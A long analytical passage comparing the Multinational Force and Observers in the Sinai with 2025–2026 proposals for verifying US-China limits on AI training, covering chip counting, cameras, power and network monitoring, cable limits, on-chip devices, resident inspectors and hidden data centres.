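The MFO is about as large now as it was during the 2020 review. MFO's *USA*, a page about the American contingent, puts it at 465 troops. They include the force's chief of staff and many of the people who run its logistics, engineering and communications. The 275 Colombians described in MFO's *Colombia* staff remote sites, patrol, and guard the northern camp. MFO's *Canada* gives that contingent as 39. The total comes from ZIF's *World Map Peace Operations 2025 2026* (2025), which a German peacekeeping institute publishes:

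| Contingent | 2020 (Orion and Thompson) | Latest figure (MFO; ZIF for the total) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 454 | 465 |
| Colombia | 275 | 275 |
| Canada | 55 | 39 |
| Whole force | 1,156 | 1,159 |

Fourteen countries now supply troops, according to the MFO. Besides the three in the table, they are Fiji, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and six European countries: Italy, Norway, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Serbia and Albania. Albania and Serbia have joined since 2020, and France has left.

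Egypt, Israel and the United States still split equally the part of the budget that other countries' donations don't cover. Crowe Bompani's *Independent auditor's report*, on the accounts for the year to September 2025, shows that each paid $24 million. MFO's *Financial Information* lists nine other governments as donors, but their contributions to running costs came to less than $2 million. Operating expenses were $74.9 million, and spending from separate funds, such as those for protecting the force and replacing old buildings, brought the total to $86.0 million.

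The United States also paid $10 million for force protection, so it contributed more cash than either Egypt or Israel. The MFO had not asked for any such money in 2021 or 2022, and it received $1 million in 2023 and $10 million in each of the next two years. The war in Gaza, just across the border from the northern Sinai, may explain the increase. Even with cameras, the MFO needs people at isolated posts. The MFO's *Latest News* records an April 2026 ceremony for new protective works at one of the remote sites, and a June exercise that included the bomb disposal team.

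### The build-up dispute

The Gaza war also strained the arrangement by which Israel approved extra Egyptian forces. In 2025 Israeli officials complained publicly that Egypt had more troops and military infrastructure in the Sinai than Israel had agreed to. Egypt answered that its forces were there to protect its border and that it had coordinated their deployment.

The MFO's inspectors were probably better placed than anyone to say who was right, since they visited the sites and could compare their counts with the agreed numbers. But they report to the two governments. The MFO (2026), in its public account of its annual meeting in January 2026, mentioned "advanced verification work in key areas" and efforts to help the two sides talk, but did not mention any violation or the dispute over the build-up. Its news items for the rest of the year were about visits, safety, Ramadan meals and a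 fitness class.

The inspectors may have found violations despite this silence, and the MFO could have lost the access it depended on if it had spoken out. A finding would not have settled the dispute anyway. If the inspectors had confirmed that Egypt was over the agreed numbers, Israel would still have had to choose whether to accept the excess, bargain over it or ask Washington to press Egypt. In 2012 it had accepted a deployment that it had not approved in advance. Israel could also have decided that it had approved too much, even if the inspectors had cleared Egypt.

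The United States could use its roughly $1.3 billion in annual military aid to put pressure on Egypt, but it also needed Egypt for other purposes. In October 2026, it waived a human rights condition on that aid, citing the war with Iran, according to a headline in Al-Monitor, a Middle East news site. It was therefore unlikely to add a new condition over battalions in the Sinai.

That month, Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, warned that Israel would seize the Sinai if Egypt attacked. Sisi replied in a speech at Egypt's military academy for the 53rd anniversary of the October 1973 war. According to Al-Monitor's *Sisi says Egypt has no ‘territorial ambitions’ after Israel’s Smotrich threatens Sinai* (2026), he said Egypt had no "hidden agendas" or "territorial ambitions" and wanted only to protect its borders and security. He called the 1979 treaty the sole "governing framework" for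 relations with Israel.

Smotrich's threat was conditional, and a finance minister does not command the army. But it concerned the whole peninsula, which Israel had given back in exchange for the treaty, and inspectors could not have addressed it by counting Egyptian battalions. Sisi's reply was about Egypt's intentions, which inspectors cannot measure.

The two governments meanwhile went on running the MFO together. On 20 October the MFO announced that Brigadier Grant Motley of New Zealand would be its next commander, with the approval of both Egypt and Israel. He was to succeed Major General Michael Garraway of Australia, who had taken over in March 2024, according to MFO's *News & Media*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *قيادة جديدة للقوات الدولية في سيناء تعزز استمرار معاهدة السلام المصرية* (2026) reported on 3 December that the command had changed hands at a ceremony in Sharm el-Sheikh. Israel's approval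 was announced in the same autumn that one of its ministers was talking about seizing the Sinai.

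## Proposals for outside sensors at AI data centres, 2025 to 2026

The monitors in the Sinai looked for soldiers, vehicles and aircraft. Anyone monitoring an agreement on artificial intelligence would have to look mainly at computer chips.

AI chips are processors that do many simple calculations at once. Developers link thousands of them to train an advanced model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes AI chips, but the chips need not be so closely linked. Data centres house the chips and supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. Nvidia's H100 is the usual yardstick. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and 100,000 draw about 130 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces.

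The United States and China do most of the world's advanced AI development, and neither would want to hold back if the other might secretly continue. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the two governments could check on each other. They assumed a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Verification devices would therefore have to work even if the cheating government controlled the building, the staff and the chips.

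### What an agreement might limit

The simplest limit is on the total computing used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards AI much more capable than humans as a threat to human survival.

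The draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At half their top speed, 16 H100s do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. The upper threshold is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about three times as much computation. Advocates of limits disagree on where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on training, and the highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest.

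An agreement could also limit the kind of work that chips do, for instance by allowing inference but not large training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, a rule that developers must test whether an advanced model could help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing the model widely. A third kind of rule covers where chips are located. The draft treaty would require every group larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to be in a declared building. This rule usually has to come first, because with today's chips, nobody can check what a chip is doing without knowing where it is.

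Limits on computing only indirectly limit how dangerous a model can be. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for two years, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that had once needed nine times as much computing. The draft also restricts research because the rule could fail even if the sensors worked perfectly.

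### Ratings and lead times

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of dozens of measures. "High" means that they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year.

| Measure | Feasibility | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting the chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of the perimeter and gates | High | Under 2 years |
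| Limits on connection speeds between groups of chips | High | 1 to 2 years |
| Sensors for power draw and network traffic | High | 1 to 3 years |
| Locating chips by the timing of signals | High | 2 to 4 years |
| Inspectors reading the code | Medium | 1 to 2 years |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

The lead times cover design and installation. The two authors assumed that governments would be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they had low confidence in most of the lead times.

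The estimates date from late 2024, but the quicker devices may still not be ready. In mid-2025 Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific research problems were getting little or no attention. That November, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips and thought the chips were still two to five years away. The lead times probably start only when governments decide to pay for the work.

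### Gates, cameras and building plans

Perimeter and portal monitoring means watching a site's boundary and gates without observing the work inside. At a data centre it would mainly detect chips arriving or leaving. Data centres already have fences and cameras, so the new step would be to let the other side monitor the boundary and gates too. The United States and the Soviet Union used similar monitoring under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, large vehicles leaving former missile plants, but could not enter the plants.

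Unlike a missile, which has to leave its factory by road or rail, a trained model is a computer file that can leave by cable, and training happens indoors. If inspectors count the chips at the start, they can use gate monitoring to check that the number has not changed, but not to find out what the chips are doing.

Cameras inside the building could show that nobody had removed, added or altered any chips, or changed the cables between them. Scher and Thiergart expect that international inspectors would install their own cameras rather than rely on the operator's. They think this could begin at once if governments allowed access. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. Cameras could not show whether a chip was answering a student's question or training a banned model, because it looks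 the same in both cases.

Inspectors could also check the building's design. The nuclear agency compares a plant's plans with the real building, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres, where a hidden room might contain undeclared chips. This would presumably work best for new buildings, which inspectors could see before the walls were closed. Baker and colleagues class both design checks and cameras as supplements because neither could verify an agreement alone.

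### Power, heat and network traffic

A power meter can help reveal undeclared chips. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s, the site should draw about 13 megawatts. If it draws 19.5, the extra 6.5 megawatts would be enough for another 5,000 chips. The comparison becomes much harder if the building also contains older AI chips or ordinary computers, whose consumption is less predictable.

Power and heat readings are most useful for showing that chips are off, because a chip without electricity cannot train anything and an idle building soon cools. Under the draft treaty, operators would have to switch off any chips whose work the monitors could not verify. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort that makes control of declared sites reliable. A shutdown would be very expensive, since hospitals, banks and businesses may depend on the same chips.

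It is harder to tell from power use what kind of work the chips are doing. Training often makes thousands of chips start and stop together. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, power draw sometimes jumped by tens of megawatts in an instant. Inference tends to follow a different pattern. But an operator willing to lose some efficiency could make one kind of work look like the other, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily accept that loss.

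Under one proposed remedy, an inspector reads the code once, confirms that the chips are doing permitted work, and records their power and network patterns. After that, the monitors only need to check that the patterns still match. If the operator changes the software, the inspector has to read the code again, which might mean frequent visits because developers update their software often.

Baker and colleagues would have the operator declare all the work its chips have done, and monitors would check that this accounts for nearly all the computing the sensors recorded. Even an honest declaration may fall short of the recorded total, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A training run declared as 10²⁵ operations might really have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, and the unexplained difference would be five times the draft treaty's limit for an entire training run. The method therefore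 suits an agreement with generous limits much better than a strict one.

Network taps would collect more detailed evidence by copying a sample of the data passing between servers. Monitors would then compare the sample with the operator's declared work. The strongest version would cover all traffic between chips, but engineers would have to redesign hardware that manufacturers often build into the same package as the chip. The taps would also be useless if the traffic was encrypted and the operator did not share the key.

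Another approach is to limit the network instead of reading its traffic. Chips in a large training run have to keep exchanging corrections to the model, while groups of chips running text inference need to send each other very little. Inspectors could therefore have the operator divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between them. The groups could still answer questions in text, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could use cameras and occasional visits to confirm that nobody had changed the cables.

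This is probably the most promising of the devices for the near future, because it needs no new chips and no access to code. Its two main weaknesses are that slow connections might also obstruct permitted work with images and video, and that researchers are finding ways to train models over slower connections. The draft treaty would therefore restrict that research.

### Devices on the chips, and resident inspectors

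A chip could help prove where it is by responding to signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. That might be enough to show that the chip is not in a particular country. The chip would sign each response with a secret key, and the method would fail if someone extracted the key and used it elsewhere.

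Chips could also keep signed records of the work they do. Baker and colleagues think such records could eventually give a clearer view than any other technical method, because outside sensors provide only indirect evidence of what a chip is doing. But the chip's owner would have years of physical access to it, and secure hardware has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. If the chips had a flaw that software could not fix, replacing just four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

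A compromise, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, is to put a separate secure processor beside the AI chip and seal both in a box that detects tampering. Technicians could add it to existing chips, and the processor could check or restrict the chips' work without revealing the code to anyone. In some versions the box would also disable the chip if someone opened it or broke the rules. A government would have good reason to worry that a rival might learn to trigger such a device in its data centres, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve disabling a chip.

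Resident inspectors need much less new technology. They could count chips, look after the other devices, interview staff and read code. The United States already keeps two government inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would be present at any site where a developer wanted to do a training run between the two thresholds, and both would have to approve the run in writing before it began.

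Inspectors who read code would learn far more than a camera or a power meter could show, and they might take that knowledge home. They also could not be sure that the chips were running the code they had read. Scher and Thiergart see a general trade-off in which a government that allows more access can rely on less advanced technology. The measures available soonest are therefore mostly the most intrusive ones.

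### Who would own, install and read the devices

A sensor beside a rival's most valuable computers could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to use the same simple design and publish it. The host would scan the devices, take apart a random sample, and limit how much data could leave. The monitoring side would need its own protection against tampering, such as sealed cases and parts from suppliers it trusted. Precise accounting might require one sensor per chip, or millions in total. One per server rack would be much cheaper but less exact.

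They would also keep most of the readings from the monitoring government. A jointly guarded group of computers would analyse the readings. The monitoring side would supply and operate the machines, while the host would control the room and check any output. In the strictest version, only a yes or no would leave the room. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar trusted data centre, where the monitors would repeat small parts of a declared training run to see whether they got the same result. They rate it as medium, with a lead time of one to six years. Until then, they suggest that inspectors from a neutral party might read code while living on site with little outside contact.

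The draft treaty takes nearly the opposite approach to analysing the data. A new international technical body would choose the monitoring methods and collect the results, but it would have to pass everything unfiltered to the United States and China, and each would also run its own verification. Scher and colleagues think, probably rightly, that neither government would rely on anyone else's analysis. But the rule would make every sensor a greater security risk, because the other side would receive anything it recorded. The draft allows for more automated methods and less access at sensitive sites, though those are also the sites a rival would most want to inspect.

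The technical body would not be very independent, although it would look like a third party. The United States and China would initially make up the council that appoints its director, and either could veto its decisions. The council would also have to agree unanimously before anyone inspected a suspicious site, so the proposal as written would let either country block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would itself be evidence, but it would still keep the inspectors out.

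The other three papers leave the choice of institution open. Baker and colleagues think that a host could more easily trust a third party not to steal its secrets, but that a third party might take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Koopmanschap and Barten examine only whether the methods could work, not who would operate them or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

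### Sites that nobody declares

All these devices would work only in buildings that monitors knew about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the problem most likely to defeat an agreement. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because they need unusually large cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. The main evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is a single study, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but owners may also try to hide their sites.

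These sizes are worrying for a treaty as strict as the 2025 draft. At the speed assumed in the draft, 10,000 H100s would reach the banned level of training in a little over a day, 1,000 in 12 days, and 100 in about four months. Small sites would pose far less risk under an agreement with a ceiling a thousand times higher, since even 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach it.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips themselves, starting at the factory. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so monitors could follow new ones to declared buildings. Chips already in circulation are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably belong to known firms, but perhaps a million would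 remain unaccounted for.

Baker and colleagues propose three technical approaches (mechanisms on the chips, network taps, and sensors for power and heat) and three that rely on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence). These last three could reveal a hidden site that no sensor covers, and governments could start using them sooner than most of the devices. But nobody knows how well they would work against a small, carefully chosen team, and such teams may shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

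### Diplomacy and trials by December 2026

Rival states do not appear to have tried any of these devices on each other, though they might not announce it if they had. In the closest trial that Baker and colleagues describe, the British government's AI Security Institute worked with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, to test a model on chips designed to protect both the model and the test questions. It was a useful test of one component, but Anthropic took part willingly and nobody was checking for hidden work.

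During a state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the announcement came with trade commitments. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention inspections or monitoring equipment. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese government calls it AI. An incident channel could still be useful, but each side would learn only what the other chose to tell it.

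Researchers have continued to work on verification between the United States and China. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of what past cooperation suggests about the possibilities and limits of such verification.

By late November President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. The proposed sensors would be little help in checking compliance, because a power meter or camera in a data centre cannot show who decided to launch a strike.

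## Where the Sinai comparison holds for AI facilities and where it fails

People who write about verifying AI agreements take most of their examples from nuclear arms control, and none of them appears to use the Sinai. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major verified agreements outside the nuclear field since the Second World War, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe. *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission* suggested the Sinai as a model for the Jordan valley, Peres for the Golan Heights, and Vannoni for regional disputes in general. The comparison with AI facilities is therefore this reference's own, and no specialist has tested it.

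### Four design steps and an invented data centre

Vannoni ends his study with a method for designing cooperative monitoring. It has four steps, and designers may have to go back and forth between them:

1. Define the context: who will take part, what they want, and what their politics allow.
2. Write the provisions, including a right to check them.
3. List the observable signs, meaning the physical things that would show whether someone is keeping each provision.
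4. Compare the options for detecting those signs. The designers weigh how far each option intrudes against how easily a cheat could get round it, and consider its cost, its reliability and the skill it needs.

Pregenzer, Vannoni and Biringer went through the same steps for the Sinai in *Cooperative Monitoring of Regional Security Agreements*. The table compares the Sinai with an invented data centre, whose numbers are all illustrative.

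| Step | Sinai II | Invented data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Egypt wants the passes back, Israel wants warning, and both want Americans there | The United States and China each want to know if the other starts a very large training run |
| Provisions | No army in the passes | No training run above 10²⁶ operations, and fixed limits on chips and wiring |
| Observable signs | Soldiers and vehicles, and the vibration, sound and heat they produce | The number of chips, the cables between them, and the power they draw |
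| Options | Buried sensors, watch stations and UN patrols | Cameras, power meters, gate checks and resident inspectors |

The data centre has 12,800 H100 chips and answers written questions for businesses. It could be in either country. If all its chips worked on one model at half their top speed, they would reach the training limit in about 90 days, so the site could carry out about four forbidden runs a year.

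The context is the least certain part of the example. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a similar agreement between Washington and Beijing that would require each to declare its largest training runs and let the other monitor them. Daley thinks they might accept this if neither expected a small lead in AI to become permanent. A government that expected a lasting monopoly would not want to warn its rival. The talks the two governments have agreed to hold are much less ambitious, and an article from Brookings, an American think tank, argues against treating them as an arms control negotiation. Vannoni would probably accept that for now, since he thinks rigorous monitoring may be unnecessary when the main aim is to start a dialogue. The example assumes the two governments are past that stage.

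The main provision, a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, is too vague to monitor. An operator might stop a run just below the limit and resume it a month later under another name, or split it between two sites. Itshak Lederman, the Israeli officer who studied the Sinai agreements, warned that vague terms make it easy for one side to do something the other regards as a violation. This happened in the Sinai when the Egyptian team building the surveillance station brought in more people and vehicles than the Protocol allowed. The two governments settled the matter by letting up to 100 people enter each station in daylight.

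The agreement for the invented site therefore adds rules about things an inspector can see. The 12,800 chips must be arranged in 100 groups of 128, with fast cables inside each group and only slow ones between groups. Nobody may move a chip or a cable without giving notice.

These rules greatly reduce what the monitors need to know. A single group would take almost 25 years to reach the limit by itself, so as long as the groups cannot work together efficiently, the monitors do not have to find out what any chip is calculating. But this depends heavily on the limit. The draft treaty of 2025 would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the limit in the example. One group could exceed that in about three months, so correct wiring would not show that the ban was being obeyed.

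Cameras can watch the cables and doors, and inspectors can count the chips. A power meter would also help, because the site should draw about 17 megawatts at full load and many extra chips would raise that figure. But the meter could not rule out a forbidden run. One run would take a quarter of the site's yearly computing capacity, so an error that large in the monitors' estimate of its total computing could hide a whole run.

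Suppose a camera shows a technician laying a cable between two groups. A resident inspector checks this against the notices of planned maintenance, as the duty officer in the Sinai checked a column of trucks against the list of authorised convoys. If there is no notice, the inspector goes to look. Someone may have replaced a slow cable without filing a notice. If the cable is fast, the inspector reports it to both governments at the same time.

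The inspectors could spend a day on this. In the Sinai, trucks could drive through a pass in an hour, so a report had to arrive within minutes. Here, even the whole site would need three months to finish a forbidden run. Ten identical sites working together on the same model could finish it in nine days, which would shrink the margin. Daley points out that a report comes too late to serve as a warning if someone has already trained and copied the model.

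### Methods that could carry over

Both sides could understand the old army sensors in the Sinai. That was the sensors' main advantage, and the cameras, meters and cable checks in the example share it. These checks also need few specialists. The Sinai technicians learned to operate their equipment quickly, and counting chips should not be much harder. Inspectors who had to judge code or models would be difficult to recruit. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

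Readings from simple equipment can still reveal a lot when analysed. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, and that future AI systems may get more out of stored data than present ones. The Sinai mission destroyed its paper charts after 30 days. An AI agreement could adopt the same rule, but it would be harder to enforce because a government could secretly keep a digital copy.

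Sending the same report to everyone at once would also work at a data centre. Hungary and Romania did something similar when they agreed in 1991 to let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Pregenzer and colleagues describe how technicians from both countries developed two sets of film together, and each country kept one. But monitors at an AI laboratory should share only their findings and keep the raw readings inside the site, because findings are much safer to share. A Sinai report that three jeeps had entered the Mitla Pass revealed nothing else of value, but a month of power readings from a laboratory might reveal valuable information beyond what the monitors were checking.

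The Sinai mission had a narrow task. Its official history says, "A violation either occurs or does not occur," and the staff seldom had to use discretion. An inspector can apply that standard to a missing chip or an extra cable, but not to a rule against dangerous models. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make this point with sarin, a nerve agent that has no civilian use. A chemical weapons inspector only has to find out whether sarin is present. But the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so someone would have to judge what the model can do.

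A narrow rule can go out of date. An army in the Giddi Pass was as much of a threat in 1980 as in 1976, but a limit on training could become too loose within a year or two as developers learn to do more with less computing. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities by using more computing on each answer, without a new training run. The governments could review the limit every year without changing the monitors' job, but they would then have to renegotiate the hardest part of the agreement each time.

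The Sinai system's Joint Commission is also worth copying, mainly because it could discuss a violation without Egypt or Israel having to accuse the other. The Americans reported every violation they thought significant to the commission. States are often reluctant to make accusations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual readings to trigger inspections automatically, noting that governments have tended not to demand special inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. Automatic triggers would be even more useful in an agreement between the United States and China, since both are great powers.

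A commission for AI would have harder cases. The Sinai commission handled stray jeeps and aircraft, and it could leave a case unresolved because little depended on it. An unexplained tenth of a data centre's computing might be a bookkeeping error or part of a forbidden run. The commission would have to agree beforehand how much unexplained computing it would tolerate, and technical experts could not make that decision for it. Daley gives an example from early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

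The surveillance stations at Giddi look like the closest parallel to an AI data centre, because the Americans could inspect them but had no authority to study the listening equipment. Inspectors at a data centre could likewise count chips and follow cables without reading any code.

Inspecting a site without studying its secret equipment works only for some rules. The Sinai agreement limited the weapons at the stations but not the listening equipment, so the Americans could check compliance without understanding that equipment. A limit on AI training, however, restricts what the secret equipment itself does. Inspectors who may not study the chips can count them, locate them and check how the operator has connected them, but they cannot check a rule about what the chips compute. The invented data centre stays within these bounds only because its wiring mostly enforces the limit. Even a simple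 count can miss things. According to Roberts, the mission's deputy director, Israel kept prohibited weapons at its station that the inspectors did not find.

### Conditions that would be missing

Egypt and Israel both wanted American money, arms and goodwill, and an attack through the American positions would have put all of that at risk. The United States was the patron in the Sinai, and neither it nor China has a patron of this kind. An outside monitor could therefore tell them about cheating but could not impose serious consequences for it.

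The United States and China might be able to give each other reasons to keep an AI agreement. At a reception in May 1978, Israel's president, Ephraim Katzir, asked Siilasvuo, the UN's chief coordinator, whether Israel could trust the Egyptians. In his memoirs, which Vannoni quotes, Siilasvuo says he answered that he would trust nobody, and that Israel should build economic ties that gave Egypt a reason to keep the agreement. Daley suggests something similar for AI, with the two governments agreeing in advance on penalties such as closer inspection or a loss of access to each other's markets. The trade penalties would work only if both sides valued the trade and had not already restricted it for other reasons. The United States limits the sale of advanced chips to China, and China limits the sale of rare-earth metals, so some of the obvious penalties are already in use.

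Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. The sensors in the Sinai lay in empty desert, where there was little to learn except who was driving past. A data centre may hold a company's most valuable models, a bank's records and military work, all on the same kind of chip. Daley describes a possible vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts the monitors' access, so the monitors know less. Politicians on the other side cite the remaining doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. The Sinai mission avoided this at the passes because a closer look at a truck gave away little.

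The most complete answer comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Their scheme works in three stages:

1. As the operator's computers work, they produce a stream of short codes calculated from the data they handle. Nobody can work back from a code to the data, but anyone who later changed the data would get a different code. Both governments keep the codes.
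2. When a check is due, the operator sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre whose machines both governments have inspected.
3. The neutral centre confirms that the data match the earlier codes and runs the other government's tests on them. It releases only the results and then deletes the data.

A neutral centre runs the rival's tests on the operator's data, and neither side sees what the other submitted. Testing the data directly would give a far clearer result than a power reading.

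Countries cannot do this yet. Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious effort could produce the devices and the neutral centre. Even then, the scheme could not cover an AI system that uses the internet while it works, because data could enter or leave. For military sites they suggest, more speculatively, that the two governments inspect and seal a small data centre inside a shipping container. Its owner would then take it to a secret place, where it would keep reporting. The container would lose most of its value if a rival could work out its location from the readings, for example by setting off a small earthquake and noting exactly when its sensors detected the tremor.

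An agreement could also start with civilian sites and leave military ones for later. Vannoni thinks a limited system that works now may be better than a complete one that nobody can install yet. But a government could move forbidden training to a military site, so starting with civilian sites would serve more to practise monitoring than to enforce a limit.

Telling forbidden work from permitted work is also difficult. A tank shakes the ground more than a jeep does, but a forbidden training run may look much like a permitted one, especially if the operator disguises it. Observers in the Sinai faced some of the same difficulty, because they had to read a vehicle's markings to find out whose it was.

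An AI monitor could look for something like those markings by having the operator declare each job and re-running samples of it on computers that both sides trust. Or the agreement could make the forbidden work physically difficult, as the slow cables do in the example, so that nobody has to recognise it.

The wiring rule works only if training over slow connections stays inefficient, and it may not. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites with little loss. If the 100 groups in the hypothetical data centre could train together at half their normal speed, they would reach the limit in six months, and the rule would fail. At a tenth of their normal speed they would need two and a half years, and the rule would still be quite useful, at least if inspectors checked the site every few months and the operator had to start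 again after each check. Otherwise, the rule would only delay the operator.

The terrain in the Sinai also made monitoring easier, because a large army had to bring its supplies through one of a few known places. An AI operator, however, can divide chips among many buildings. Scher and Thiergart describe several sites with about 5,000 chips each that together carry out one large run. A rule that exempted sites of that size would miss such a run.

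The small number of factories that make advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to a mountain pass. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips from there to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Scher and colleagues would also gather existing chips in declared facilities where inspectors could see them. Both ideas need the cooperation of the countries with the factories and a reasonably complete count of the chips already sold. The count could miss a few thousand chips, but not the million or so that researchers cannot trace. With the limit in the example, 10,000 hidden H100s would take almost four months to complete a forbidden run, and 1,000 would take more than three years.

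The Sinai passes were also an imperfect chokepoint, since the Americans did not watch the coast road. But Israel had its own listening station and aircraft, which gave it another chance to notice anything the American sensors might miss.

Governments can watch each other's AI industries in this way too, but they see much less. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) sort ten methods by how much access they require, and some need little or none. Satellites and spies may find a data centre, but they cannot reliably show what the chips inside are doing. Outside monitors at AI facilities would therefore have to do a much larger share of the verification than the Americans did at the passes.

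An agreement could make each side's own surveillance more useful. Several Cold War treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union prohibited interference with the other side's satellites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015 and found ten bans on such interference and seven on concealment, all in bilateral agreements. The United States and China could likewise promise not to hide the cooling equipment and power lines of data centres.

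They would then need a right to inspect whatever the satellites found. In the Sinai today, the MFO must carry out an extra inspection within 48 hours if either country asks for one. In two days, an operator could erase every file in a data centre but would struggle to remove 10,000 chips and the cooling equipment. Quick inspections would therefore work much better against hidden sites than against hidden training at a declared site.

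### Who could be the monitor

In 1975 Egypt and Israel turned to the United States, the one country they both needed. The United States and China don't both need any one country in that way, so those two would have to choose a monitor for other reasons.

Rivals usually inspect each other. Using the same database of verification mechanisms, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that the parties did their own inspecting in 58 of the 61 bilateral cases. For example, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. Neither government had to trust an outsider, but both had to admit their rival's inspectors, and each had a reason to treat them properly because its own people were in the other country.

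Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, extends this idea to the machines. Each side would supply a computer that it trusts, so the two sides would not need to agree on a neutral party. Both computers would repeat samples of the declared work, and the two sides would compare the results. If the results differed, at least one machine would be faulty or rigged. The system would also need devices that copy network traffic, and both governments would have to let a rival's computer handle sensitive data under strict controls.

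Neutral countries are hard to find in AI. Singapore is a natural candidate because American and Chinese AI companies are both opening offices there, and Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, asks whether it could become Asia's neutral AI hub. But according to Fortune (2025), Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country to have signed Pax Silica, an American declaration on AI supply chains, as of December 2025. The other members include close American allies such as Australia and Britain, so China would have reason to doubt Singapore's independence. Singapore might still be acceptable as the location of a neutral data centre, since both governments could inspect the building. Harack and colleagues suggest several such centres under different governments, so that a country that disputed one centre's result could ask for a result from another.

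A private company would have the same problem. American rules require an outside laboratory to check Nvidia's H200 chips before they go to China, but The Next Web reports that the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States. The laboratory is not a party to the sale, but it is not neutral between the two countries. This arrangement works for one government's export controls, but China would hardly accept such a laboratory as the judge of a mutual agreement.

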